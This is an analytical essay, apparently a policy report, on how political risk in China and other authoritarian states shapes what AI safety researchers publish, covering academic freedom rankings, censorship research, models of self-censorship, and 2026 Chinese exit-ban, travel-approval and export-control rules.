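# What AI safety researchers in China and other authoritarian states can say in public, and what international risk assessments miss

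## The question, the people and the kinds of statement at issue

Frontier AI safety is the study of severe harms from the most capable general-purpose AI models. It covers misuse, in which people use a model to do damage, such as by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. Governments learn about these dangers partly from international risk assessments, reports in which experts from many countries summarise the evidence. Those experts rely heavily on published research. Some researchers live in China and other authoritarian states, where some statements can have far worse consequences for the people who make them than they would elsewhere. The published record may therefore lack findings and arguments that researchers there could supply. It is hard to tell which ones, because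 unpublished work leaves few traces.

Suppose two researchers, one at a university in London and one at a university in Shanghai, in the same week discover the same flaw in a popular open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and test). Given a certain kind of prompt, the model stops refusing and gives competent help with a cyberattack.

The London researcher takes some risks by publishing. The company behind the model may threaten legal action or withhold early access to its next one. A funder with industry money may lose interest, and colleagues may complain that the paper gives attackers instructions. A foreign researcher who loses the job could also lose the visa. Prison is very unlikely unless the work drew on classified material, and nobody will put pressure on the researcher's parents.

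The Shanghai researcher could lose most of the same things and faces further risks. The university may mark down the researcher's political conduct and refuse a promotion. Censors may delete the paper or a post about it. Officials may summon the researcher for a talk, forbid travel abroad with an exit ban or, in the most extreme case, prosecute. Most of this is improbable for a dry paper about a prompt, but less so if the paper adds that the regulator approved the model without checking for the flaw.

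Personal risk is the chance that a researcher is penalized for a statement, multiplied by the severity of the penalty. A one-in-a-thousand chance of prison may well be a greater risk than a one-in-ten chance of an angry call from a company. Self-censorship means withholding or softening a view, or avoiding a topic, because of an expected penalty. A sensitive topic is one on which publishing is known or suspected to bring official displeasure. Researchers often have to rely on suspicion because they have no complete list of such topics.

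Researchers may stay silent for reasons other than fear. The person in Shanghai, like the person in London, may have agreed to give the company three months to fix the flaw, may think concerns about cyber misuse are overblown, or may find the result too dull to write up.

### Three kinds of statement

The researcher could report the flaw in several kinds of publication. One is a technical safety paper, which describes a method or mechanism without accusing anyone, for example by showing that a certain type of refusal training fails against prompts of a certain form. Another is a red-team finding, which comes from deliberately trying to make a named model behave harmfully. Naming the model in effect names the company that made it. The researcher could also write a governance critique, arguing that a government or company regulates, deploys or develops AI badly.

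Governance critique needs to be divided by target, because the term covers both some of the safest and some of the most dangerous things a researcher can write. The target may be a company ("This company released its model too early"), a foreign government ("Washington has no adequate rules for this", written from Shanghai) or the researcher's own government ("Our own regulator tests for the wrong things"). Beijing seems unlikely to punish a researcher in Shanghai for criticising Washington, and an American in Ohio takes little risk by criticising Beijing. Ten articles by a Chinese scholar attacking American AI policy are therefore not evidence that Chinese scholars may criticise Chinese policy.

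These kinds of statement overlap, and they overlap more in China. To launch a model there legally, a company must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and meet its standards, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda. A red-team finding about a Chinese model already on the market can therefore be read as a finding about the officials who approved it. Where no regulator has approved a model, the same finding embarrasses only the company.

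Timing also affects what researchers can safely say. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent scientists, argues that savvy experts in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, but have considerable leeway on their own subject while the leadership has not made up its mind. One of the three, Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. That is a strong public position on governance for the head of a state-backed body, though supporting a general pause is very different from criticizing Beijing. If the essay is right about leeway, a statement that is safe one year could become risky the next because the leadership has settled on a position.

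### Authoritarian states and a measure of academic freedom

An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections, and whose courts and press cannot reliably protect a person the government wants to punish. V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that asks country experts to rate political institutions, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, according to beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), a repost of the project's own summary. The discussion below focuses mostly on China, which has both a large AI industry and a public literature on AI safety, and uses Russia, Iran and the Gulf monarchies mainly for comparison.

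The standard measure of how free academics are comes from the same project. Our World in Data's *Academic freedom index* (2026) describes it as an estimate of how far academics can research, teach, publish and express opinions without interference, on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical model combines expert ratings on five indicators:

- freedom to research and teach
- freedom of academic exchange and dissemination
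- the institutional autonomy of universities
- campus integrity, meaning the absence of surveillance and security infringements on campus
- freedom of academic and cultural expression

The latest edition of the Academic Freedom Index (2026) draws on 2,357 experts and gives the state of affairs at the end of 2025. It presents the country scores as points on a chart, in order, with a bar for the uncertainty around each. Counting down the chart gives these positions, where 1 is the freest:

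| Country | Position among 179 countries and territories | Band |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 82 | top 40–50% |
| United States | 117 | bottom 30–40% |
| United Arab Emirates | 149 | bottom 10–20% |
| Russia | 151 | bottom 10–20% |
| China | 170 | bottom 10% |
| Saudi Arabia | 171 | bottom 10% |
| Iran | 173 | bottom 10% |

The United States scores 0.40, and Czechia, at the top, scores 0.98, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Academic Freedom Index*, a news report on the update. Where two countries' uncertainty bars overlap, nobody can say for certain which is freer, according to the Academic Freedom Index itself, so the order of China, Saudi Arabia and Iran means little. Readers also cannot compare scores with those in older editions, because new experts join each year and existing ones may revise their past ratings.

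The ranking only loosely follows regime type. Kuwait, a Gulf monarchy, ranks four places above the United States, and India, which holds competitive elections, ranks five places below Russia. Hong Kong, which the index rates separately, ranks 32 places above mainland China.

The index is a rather blunt guide to the personal risks AI researchers face. It covers universities, while much frontier AI research happens in companies and state-backed laboratories, and it does not separate computer scientists from historians. It also combines how often a government interferes and how harshly it does so into a single number, even though a frozen grant and a prison sentence are very different risks. The index does support the more modest claim that academics in China, Russia, Iran and much of the Gulf work under tighter political constraint than academics in Britain do.

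### What anquan means

*Anquan* (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. Readers can tell which is meant from the word before it, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). But when that word is "artificial intelligence" (人工智能安全), the meaning is ambiguous. The phrase may refer to keeping a model under human control, keeping hackers out of it, or keeping it from producing text that the Party considers a threat, since official standards treat political content as a safety matter.

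The Chinese word anquan can mean either "safety" or "security", and people have drawn large conclusions from how it is translated. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI anquan, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw in the pledge a "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking about safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville, at the China Media Project, thinks Singer reads too much into the word. He points out that ten of the seventeen signatories also contributed to a national standard whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values".

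Colville's evidence shows that political control is part of what the signatories mean by anquan, and quite possibly the main part. It does not rule out that they also mean catastrophic risk, and he grants that some of the 31 risks match international standards. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, argues that the term has been widening in Chinese policy documents to include existential risk. Both claims can be true, since a company that signs a pledge on anquan can mean both political control and catastrophic risk. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it means either one.

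Because anquan can mean both "safety" and "security", a keyword search for AI anquan returns papers on content filtering and network security along with papers on loss of control, so a raw count exaggerates how much frontier safety work exists. Translating every instance as "security" hides work that a researcher in London would recognise as AI safety. The ambiguity may also be useful to Chinese researchers, because a scientist who worries about loss of control can study it under a heading that officials already approve of.

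### The Chinese organisations

Six names come up repeatedly in the evidence:

- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research laboratory that, in Logogram's judgement, does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.
- CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.
- TC260 is the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, including those for AI.
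- Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and reports on the Chinese field in English.
- CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, studies foreign and security policy and takes part in unofficial dialogues with foreign experts.
- CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing Chinese institutions that represents the country abroad in roughly the way national AI safety institutes represent others.

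Only Concordia AI is clearly outside the state sector, and it works under the same laws as the rest. The list includes no independent Chinese watchdog of government AI policy.

### Who runs more risk, and who runs less

"A researcher in China" is too coarse a category. *Solving Agency Problems in Chinese Universities* (Kaiser, 2026) describes how the Communist Party runs state-funded universities, and its account suggests large differences between researchers. Each university has a Party committee, which has formal decision-making power, and a president, who largely carries out the committee's decisions and often sits on it. Since 2017, each university has also had to maintain a Party office, now effectively merged with human resources, that oversees academics and their "ethics", which include patriotism and support for Party leadership. Recent regulations make ethics the top criterion in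 annual performance reviews, and academics who fail on it may lose the chance of promotion.

It is less clear how often that happens. Kaiser's sources are legal and political documents, 25 interviews and a survey, which are better evidence of how the system works than of how often anyone uses it. She notes that the assessors have discretion and may have competing interests, such as keeping a productive scientist who brings in money.

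According to Kaiser, the tightening has hit the humanities and social sciences hardest, while science and technology have received more support, and AI is among the state's named priorities. Academics get their way where their interests coincide with the state's. An engineer who publishes technical safety research is therefore in a comfortable position by Chinese standards, but has less protection when writing about whether the government regulates AI well, because that question belongs to the social sciences.

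Employers also differ, but those with more income of their own are not necessarily less supervised. Leading universities such as Tsinghua earn a good part of their income from sources other than the state, while many lesser ones depend on the state completely. Yet the Party's Central Committee has the final say over the top two posts at 31 universities, including Tsinghua.

Seniority seems to give researchers more freedom in some ways and less in others. *See how academic freedom is changing around the world*, in Scientific American, reports a survey of more than 6,000 researchers published in high-impact journals. Those with over 50 publications were the most likely to say they had complete autonomy over their research, while those with ten or fewer were the most likely to say that their institution's priorities influenced it moderately. This is only a hint that junior researchers have less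 freedom, because the survey asked about institutional priorities, not political fear, and did not single out China. Many senior Chinese academics also hold Party or administrative posts, and Kaiser expects career considerations to make them more attentive to political demands.

Foreign ties can protect a researcher, since a co-author in Toronto can raise the alarm if something happens, but they can also give officials a reason to look more closely. Officials can also put pressure on a researcher's family, so a Chinese researcher who has moved to California still faces personal risk if their parents live in Shanghai.

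Researchers in democracies also face pressure, and it has increased lately. On the Academic Freedom Index's scale from 0 to 4, the autonomy of American universities fell from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025, first because of state government actions and then because of federal ones, which included freezing or ending thousands of research grants. An American safety researcher on a federal grant had reason to think about wording in 2025. *Uh ... what's going on with academic freedom?*, by Amanda in the data newsletter Not-Ship, attributes Britain's low position partly to a chilling effect on people who study politically charged topics. Confidentiality agreements keep many AI company employees quiet in any country.

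In the American case, the courts also provided a remedy. When the Trump administration cut research funding, opponents sued. Courts rejected some of the limits, and according to the Academic Freedom Index, their rulings led to the reinstatement of most of the grant applications the government had turned down.

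## Theory: how the risk of punishment changes what is said and what silence means

Suppose the Shanghai researcher has written up the flaw and must decide whether to publish. In the simplest model of that choice, the researcher speaks if the expected benefit, B, exceeds the probability of punishment, p, times its cost, C:

B > p × C

The right-hand side is the personal risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing is worth 10 points to the researcher. A 5% chance of a blocked promotion, which the researcher rates at 50 points, subtracts 2.5. A one-in-a-thousand chance of prison, rated at 10,000 points, subtracts another 10. The total risk of 12.5 is greater than the benefit of 10, so the researcher stays silent, mostly for fear of a prison sentence that would almost certainly never have come. A short list of imprisoned researchers is therefore poor evidence that the others feel free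 to speak.

The same weighing of benefit against risk applies to each sentence of the paper. The remark about the regulator may add one point of benefit and most of the risk, so it is sensible to cut it and publish the rest, and readers will never know it was there.

Researchers deciding whether to speak weigh the risk of punishment against their own benefit from speaking. Loury points out in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* that candour can improve what everybody knows, but the speaker personally suffers the consequences. A warning that would save a hospital from a cyberattack counts only as far as the researcher cares about the hospital or gets credit for saving it. Even researchers who judge their risks perfectly will therefore say less than the public would want.

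Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) model this choice in more detail in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*. Each person has a desired level of dissent between 0 and 1 and expresses some level up to that. The authority doesn't punish dissent below its tolerance level, but punishes any it notices above that level. It is more likely to notice stronger dissent. People also differ in boldness, which is how much they value speaking their minds relative to avoiding punishment.

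The results depend on whether the punishment grows with the offence. If it is proportional, the paper's formula implies that a person with a boldness of 0.9, facing a tolerance of 0.2, surveillance of 0.5 and severity of 1, will say at most 0.5. Somebody whose real view is 0.4 states it in full and risks punishment, while somebody at 0.8 tones it down to 0.5. If the authority punishes every offence equally, both say only 0.2, because a small offence is punished as heavily as a large one. Only people with a boldness above 1.25 would speak out under that rule, and they would state their views in full.

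Daymude and colleagues assume that China combines low tolerance with harsh, proportional punishment. If they are right, some of the mildly critical papers published there come from mild critics and others from severe critics who have toned down their criticism, and readers cannot tell which is which.

The paper also simulates an authority that adjusts its policy step by step. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority loosens its rules until it tolerates everything, then tightens them, and ends up with almost no dissent and little need to punish anyone. When the simulated population is bold enough, the authority usually settles on tolerance instead. Few punishments can therefore mean either that the authority is tolerant or that its threats deter almost all dissent. The paper likens the loosening and tightening to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, in which he invited criticism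 and then sent thousands of the critics to penal camps and labour exile. The comparison illustrates the model but doesn't test it. It does point to a danger for Chinese AI researchers, because the papers they publish while the rules are loose remain on record after the rules tighten.

### Vague rules and cautionary tales

The model's results hold even if people can only estimate what the authority tolerates. Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, thinks Chinese officials keep people guessing on purpose. His essay *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2002, available on ChinaFile) contrasts China with the Soviet Union, where the authorities issued handbooks of forbidden phrases. Link compares Chinese censorship to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. It rarely moves, and the people underneath decide for themselves what might disturb it.

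Link gives the example of a young professor outside China who cancelled a research trip in 2001, after Chinese authorities had arrested two sociologists, a US citizen and a legal US resident, on vague spying charges. She studied the Tang dynasty, which fell in 907, and didn't think the subject was dangerous, but she had no idea what was. According to Link, a vague accusation frightens more people and makes each of them give up more kinds of activity. It also helps interrogators, because a suspect who has to guess the offence may confess to something new, and it lets leaders punish whomever they like while citing a rule.

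A vague rule can suppress more speech than a clear ban or less, depending on how much researchers gain from speaking. Suppose officials punish writing on one topic out of ten, with a probability of 20% and a penalty of 100 points. If everybody knows the topic, writing on it carries an expected penalty of 20 points and writing on the other nine carries none, so researchers avoid only that topic. If nobody knows, each of the ten carries a perceived probability of 2% and an expected penalty of 2 points. A researcher who would gain 1 point from writing on any of them now avoids all ten, but one who would gain 3 points writes on all ten, including the one that officials care about. Vague rules are therefore best at suppressing remarks that benefit their author little, such as an aside about the regulator in a technical paper, and may well fail to suppress a career-making result.

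Link's evidence is mostly stories from his own circle, and he leaves out names to protect people. He has also experienced the kind of punishment he describes, since China barred him from the mainland in 1996, according to The Wire China's *Perry Link on Living with the Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2025).

*Amplifying Silence* (Stern and Hassid, 2012) reports that the state penalises, jails or physically attacks well under one in a hundred of China's journalists and lawyers. This fits the image of the snake, and it means something else must explain why the rest are cautious. Part of the paper's explanation is "control parables", stories about people who went too far, which listeners take as advice on what to avoid. Among AI researchers, such a story might be about a colleague who lost a grant after a conference talk. Even if the colleague lost the grant because of weak results, people who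 hear that the talk was to blame will still overestimate p.

People in democracies may misjudge their risks as well. *U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think* (2025) compares American academics' self-censorship with the sanctions they face, and argues that they are safer than they suppose. But for working out what is missing from the literature, researchers' beliefs about the risk matter more than the true risk, because a paper withheld out of fear is missing whether or not the danger was real.

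### Agreement that people do not mean

Fear can also lead people to say things they don't believe. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for conveying a preference other than the one you hold. *Self-censorship*, an encyclopedia article on doc.surf, distinguishes this from self-censorship with the example of a discussion in which the participants dislike a position. Those who keep quiet censor themselves, and they also falsify their preferences if the others take their silence for agreement. Those who speak in favor of the position go further by voicing an opinion they don't hold.

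Suppose our researcher thinks the government's tests for AI models are useless. Leaving the subject out of a paper is self-censorship. Opening the paper with praise for the government's far-sighted approach to testing is preference falsification, and it does more damage to the evidence. A careful reader may notice an omission, but the praise adds a false data point, and twenty such papers look like a scholarly consensus. If supporters and critics of the policy would both write the same sentence of praise, readers can't use it to tell them apart.

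### What censors tolerate

How large p is for a given statement depends on what officials object to, and scholars of Chinese censorship disagree about that. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) argue in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* that officials fear crowds far more than criticism. In the first half of 2011 they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could reach them, then checked which had disappeared. They identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and compared the deletion rate during each burst with the rate at other times. On average, it was 27 percentage points higher for events that might bring people together, such as protests, 1 point lower for government policy, and 4 points lower for other news. Scathing criticism of the state did not make deletion more likely. But censors did remove a rumour that salt protects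 people from radiation, apparently because it had sent crowds in Zhejiang province rushing to buy salt.

If the same holds for research, a Chinese academic could publish a harsh paper on Beijing's AI rules but would get into trouble for organising a campaign around it. Founding an independent society of AI safety researchers might be risky even if the society praised the government. This goes somewhat beyond the theory, because King and colleagues counted only events linked to crowds, nationalism or people who had organised protests before.

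They also found that censors heavily suppress criticism of censors. That matters for red-teaming, because Chinese standards treat political content as a safety problem. Publishing a paper on how to get past a model's political filters, or on what those filters hide, comes close to criticising the censorship system, while publishing one on how to get past its filters for bomb-making does not.

The study has large gaps, which its authors admit. They could not observe posts that people never wrote, and they did not study arrests or threats. The posts they studied also date from before Xi Jinping took power. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a reply to their work, draws the line between tolerated and forbidden speech elsewhere, between complaints about the government's performance and challenges to the Party's leadership. By that standard, saying "the tests miss cyberattacks" is tolerable, but saying "the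 Party should not control the tests" is not, even if few people read it.

Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, argues that rulers might also allow criticism because they learn from it. In his formal model, a regime lets journalists investigate lower-level officials because this improves government, but allows less of this reporting when social tension is high, since bad news could then show discontented people how many others share their discontent. An earlier version, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), describes press freedom as a check on local officials whom the central government finds hard to control.

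For AI, this suggests that Beijing would welcome a report that a company cheated on its safety tests or that a city government deployed a dangerous system. A report that the national regulator designed the tests badly would be less welcome. Beijing would be less tolerant of both kinds of report if, for example, AI had just put many people out of work. But a government that wants information does not need it to be public, and a confidential memo would inform the rulers without alarming anyone else.

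*Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes how state-owned enterprises and large private firms also press the state to suppress negative reports about themselves, or pay media companies to drop them. Publishing a red-team finding about a national champion's model may therefore be riskier than publishing the same finding about a start-up's model, even if neither embarrasses the regulator.

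Gallagher and Miller (2021) argue in *Who not what* that the speaker matters more than the content. They studied leaked logs from Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, in which managers told moderators what to delete and whom to report to the government. In the 2012 logs, a mention of a user's influence was the best predictor of an order to report that user. Extreme or inciting language also mattered, but whether the post concerned collective action, criticism of the government or local corruption made no significant difference. During a taxi strike in Hangzhou, for instance, managers let the news circulate but wanted to know who had first appealed to other cities.

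This contradicts King and colleagues less than it seems, because they counted deletions while Gallagher and Miller looked at reports to the authorities. The government might leave a post online but send officials to visit its author. If it treats researchers similarly, a doctoral student could write things in an obscure journal that a famous professor with a million followers could not. The professor's silence would then be weaker evidence than the student's that there is nothing to report, even though the professor probably knows more. But officials also offer to cooperate with influential people, so an official who contacts the professor may want advice.

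Perry (2019), in *Educated acquiescence*, puts more weight on rewards. She asks why Chinese campuses have been quiet since 1989 while protest has spread through most of the rest of society, and points to a bargain in which academics comply and the state looks after them. Universities pay generous bonuses for articles in internationally indexed journals. Propaganda departments set priorities for large grants in the humanities and social sciences. A policy paper that officials like can replace an academic publication in its author's tenure review.

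The model can accommodate this with one more term, R, for the rewards that a researcher gives up by speaking:

B > p × C + R

Researchers with nothing to fear may still never criticise the regulator, because they can earn a bonus by spending the time on a benchmark paper instead. If incentives like this explain their silence, technical safety research should flourish once the state pays for it, and criticism of governance should be scarce in journals but may exist in memos to officials. International assessors would then be missing arguments that the Chinese government already has.

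Perry describes surveillance and penalties as well as rewards, including cameras in lecture halls, apps through which students report their professors, pay cuts and, rarely, dismissals. She noted in 2019 that slower economic growth was already reducing the money for salaries and bonuses. If rewards are the main reason academics stay quiet, criticism should increase as the money runs short, unless penalties also rise.

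Universities often punish and reward researchers themselves, so a statement can be dropped before any official sees it. George (2026), in *Censorship amid academic 'excellence'*, describes a faculty at the National University of Singapore that makes staff declare in advance whether a guest speaker or topic is likely to be "controversial" or "sensitive". George has a personal stake, since the same university shelved or cancelled three of his talks. He argues that such controls affect only a minority of academics, so universities in Singapore and China can restrict speech and still rank among the world's best. China's strength in AI research is therefore not evidence that its researchers can speak freely about AI policy.

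These accounts differ about a case in which a famous professor, acting alone, posts an essay arguing that China's national regulator tests AI models for the wrong things. King and colleagues would expect the essay to stay online. In Lorentzen's model, the regime would have less reason to permit it than if it criticized a lower-level official. Gallagher and Miller would expect somebody to report the professor, and Perry would not expect the professor to write the essay in the first place.

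### How to read a silence

Readers abroad, conversely, know that nobody has reported a flaw in a model and want to know how likely it is that the flaw exists.

Suppose readers initially think there is a 50% chance of a flaw. If there is one, a safe researcher would report it with probability 0.8, and an exposed researcher, who faces a high personal risk, with probability 0.1. Neither would report a flaw that isn't there. Out of 100 cases, 50 involve a flaw, and the safe researcher stays silent in 10 of those and in all 50 cases without one. There is a flaw in 10 of these 60 silent cases, so the safe researcher's silence should lower readers' estimate from 50% to 17%. The exposed researcher stays silent in 95 cases, 45 of which involve a flaw, so that silence should lower the estimate only to 47%.

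If ten exposed researchers decide independently whether to speak, and all stay silent, the chance of a flaw falls to 26%, which is still higher than when a single safe researcher stays silent. If all ten base their decisions on the same rumour, their silence may be little more informative than one person's. But a single report from an exposed researcher proves there is a flaw in this example, because nobody raises false alarms.

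The figures of 0.8 and 0.1 are assumptions, and later evidence on how often scholars admit to holding back can narrow them only roughly. Each figure also combines the chances that a researcher looks for the flaw, finds it, and decides to publish. If exposed researchers report only a tenth of flaws because nobody pays them to look, their silence is just as uninformative as if they were afraid. The cause matters a great deal for fixing the problem, because anonymity doesn't help a researcher who lacks a grant, but it can be ignored when the only question is whether the model is dangerous.

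### How to read a unanimous statement

Some texts appear only if everyone agrees to them. Suppose ten experts negotiate a statement and any one of them can strike out a sentence. If each independently accepts a given sentence with probability 0.95, it survives with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Suppose instead that three of the ten would run a risk by signing it, so they accept it with probability only 0.3. The chance that it survives falls to 0.95⁷ × 0.3³, or about 2%, even though the other seven are just as likely to accept it as before.

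Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the experts decide independently. Three experts from the same country may well have consulted the same ministry, or may watch each other for cues. If they always accept or refuse together, the sentence's chance of acceptance rises to 0.95⁷ × 0.3, or 21%. If all ten experts tended to like the same sentences, it could be as high as 30%, but no higher, because each of the three accepts only 30% of the time. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the experts decide independently, but under any assumption the exposed members reduce the sentence's chances by at least half.

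People who draft such statements know this and adjust the wording. "Our governments do not test models adequately" might have the 2% chance. "Governments should test models adequately" might be acceptable to each of the three with probability 0.9, which raises its chance to 51% if they decide independently. The final text will then contain the second sentence, with no sign that the first was considered. Readers can reasonably conclude that the signatories were willing to endorse what the text says, but they learn very little about what the signatories think of anything it omits. The same caution applies to the real consensus statements that unofficial dialogues have produced. A refusal does not prove fear either, since all three experts may think the sentence is false.

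### Other reasons for a missing argument

Even where a gap in the public record is real, fear is only one candidate. Each of the others should leave somewhat different evidence.

| Possible reason | What would point to it rather than to fear |
|---|---|
| Sincere disagreement | Researchers give the same opinion when they are anonymous, or after they and their families have moved somewhere safe |
| Funding or lack of interest | Politically harmless topics with equally little money are just as neglected, and a new grant brings papers without any change in the risk |
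| Commercial secrecy | Company staff are silent in London and California too, while university researchers in China publish on the same models |
| Language | The argument is easy to find in Chinese and missing only in English |
| No data | Papers appear soon after a company releases an open-weight model or an agency publishes its records |

The language explanation is worth checking first, because it is easy to test and often plausible. Link himself thought in 2002 that Westerners' slowness to learn Chinese was at least as big an obstacle to good information as censorship. He put the ratio of Chinese people studying English to Americans studying Chinese at several thousand to one. Machine translation has since made Chinese papers far easier to read, but someone still has to look for them. An argument that a Chinese researcher makes in English but never in Chinese would be more suspicious,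 since officials may worry more about a domestic audience.

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. People who emigrate are not a random sample, since they may have left because they already disagreed with the government. Anonymous answers can also mislead. Link observes that China scholars, himself included, come to find a taboo natural once they have lived with it long enough, so a researcher who has avoided a question for ten years may honestly report having no interest in it.

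One cause of silence can also lead to another. Researchers may lack data on AI accidents because officials withhold it, or lack money for a study because a funder is afraid to support it. In both cases, the researchers could truthfully deny censoring themselves. The clearest evidence of fear would be a change in what researchers say when only the risk of punishment has changed. If officials punished one critic of a regulator, and within weeks other critics stopped criticizing it but kept publishing about its technical standards, neither language nor a shortage of money would convincingly explain the change.

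## Laws, travel controls and documented cases

The risks facing AI researchers in China changed in 2026, when the government introduced new grounds for exit bans in September and proposed export controls on AI technology in October. According to press reports, it also began requiring leading AI staff to get permission before travelling abroad. Older rules on secrets and software flaws still apply. None of these rules is aimed at AI safety research, and there is no publicly known case of officials using them to punish it. But researchers deciding whether to publish have to guess how officials might use them.

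| Rule | Status | Who decides | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council Order No. 841, Article 4 | In force since 15 September 2026 | Ministries, immigration authorities or provincial governments, depending on the offence | Exit ban |
| Travel approvals for leading AI staff | Known from press reports | Government agencies | Refusal of a trip |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft of 16 October 2026, with registration required in the meantime | Commerce and science ministries | Fine, exit ban or prosecution |
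| State Secrets Law | Revised version in force since 1 May 2024 | Employers, secrecy authorities and courts | Anything from discipline at work to life in prison or, in the gravest cases, death |
| Rules on software vulnerabilities | In force since 1 September 2021 | Internet regulator, industry ministry and police | Warning or fine |

### Exit bans

Premier Li Qiang signed Order No. 841, a regulation on leaving and entering the country, in summer 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The newsletter Sinocism published an English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Article 4 gives three grounds for forbidding a Chinese citizen to leave. One, passport and border fraud, hardly matters to AI researchers, but the other two might.

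Under one provision, the commerce ministry or another central government department may ban a citizen from leaving China for breaking the rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Officials therefore don't need to show that any harm occurred. Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note by the law firm DLA Piper, that the regulation sets no time limit for this offence, so officials also don't need to say when the ban will end. If a researcher in Shanghai sent a co-author in Toronto attack code that turned out to be controlled technology, the ministry could stop the researcher from attending conferences abroad for years.

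The other ground covers unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger "national security and interests". A central government department or the government of the person's home province may impose the ban once an embassy or other body has verified the facts. The ban lasts from six months to three years from the person's return to China. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) objects that the process involves no court, charge or defence. In its reading, whether giving an interview or attending a rally counts as endangering security depends on what the embassy reports, and people may discover that they cannot leave China only after they have returned.

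That is a critic's reading of a rule that had not yet taken effect. Article 4 requires an unlawful act, and criticising Beijing's AI tests at a workshop in London isn't obviously one. But a researcher has little way of checking in advance, since the same officials would decide whether the talk was unlawful and whether to impose the ban.

The Cyberspace Administration has tried to reassure travellers, writing in a post that the rules are meant for people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not for ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not ban someone merely because of their occupation or employer, and must find a violation that may endanger security.

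The text supports this reading, but the lawyers' practical advice is less comforting. They name AI research staff among the people who need particular care, and suggest that they check before travelling whether what they know is controlled, and keep a record of the check. They also ask companies to consider whether a conversation or remote access to a computer could count as a transfer of technology. A researcher who follows this advice will probably say less at a conference abroad, even if no official intended that.

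The order gives people more protection in one respect. Chinese law already allowed exit bans on security grounds, but Song and Guan note that the authorities must now give written notice of the facts, the legal basis and the possible remedies. Under Article 6, however, they may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, which are the cases in which a researcher would most want it.

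Two less noticed provisions also affect research. Article 3 lets immigration officers ask travellers about the purpose of a trip and require them to hand over electronic data, and it makes whoever writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy. Article 5 lets China refuse entry to foreigners on its countermeasures lists. A Chinese-born researcher who has become an American citizen isn't subject to exit bans on Chinese citizens, but could in principle be refused entry and be unable to visit parents in China.

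### Travel approvals for AI staff and their families

The travel approvals are different because they apply to people who have not broken any rule. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to go abroad. China already restricted travel by important university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, and in some cases by their relatives.

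A second Bloomberg report, on 28 September, described how travel controls had been extended to families, with the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needing approval even for a short trip, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, also on Newtalk. The rule isn't a total ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of all restricted staff. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the rule for relatives, and the government plans to add more people to the list, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report.

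All of this rests on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. If they are right, the approvals are hard to reconcile with the lawyers' view that occupation alone is no ground for an exit ban. Order No. 841, which one Newtalk article presents as a legal basis for tightening the controls, requires a violation under Article 4, and founding a successful start-up is not a violation. The approvals may instead depend on internal rules. Song and Guan stress that an employer's refusal to approve a trip is legally different from an exit ban, which a competent authority must impose and officers enforce at the border. Even so, an employee who is refused approval may have to cancel the trip to keep the job.

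The reported purpose is to keep technology from leaking to the United States, not to control opinions, but the approvals may still affect what people say. A company scientist who hopes to attend a conference next year, or whose daughter wants to study abroad, has a reason not to annoy whoever approves travel. In the earlier model's terms, permission to travel is a reward that the government can withdraw. Nobody has published evidence that the government has used the approvals this way. Company staff also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so if they publish less in 2026, that would not show that the travel rules were the cause.

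### Export controls on AI

Whether Article 4 threatens safety researchers depends largely on what counts as controlled technology, and in October the government proposed a much longer list. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), covers 23 technologies related to large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. From 16 October until the final version takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad.

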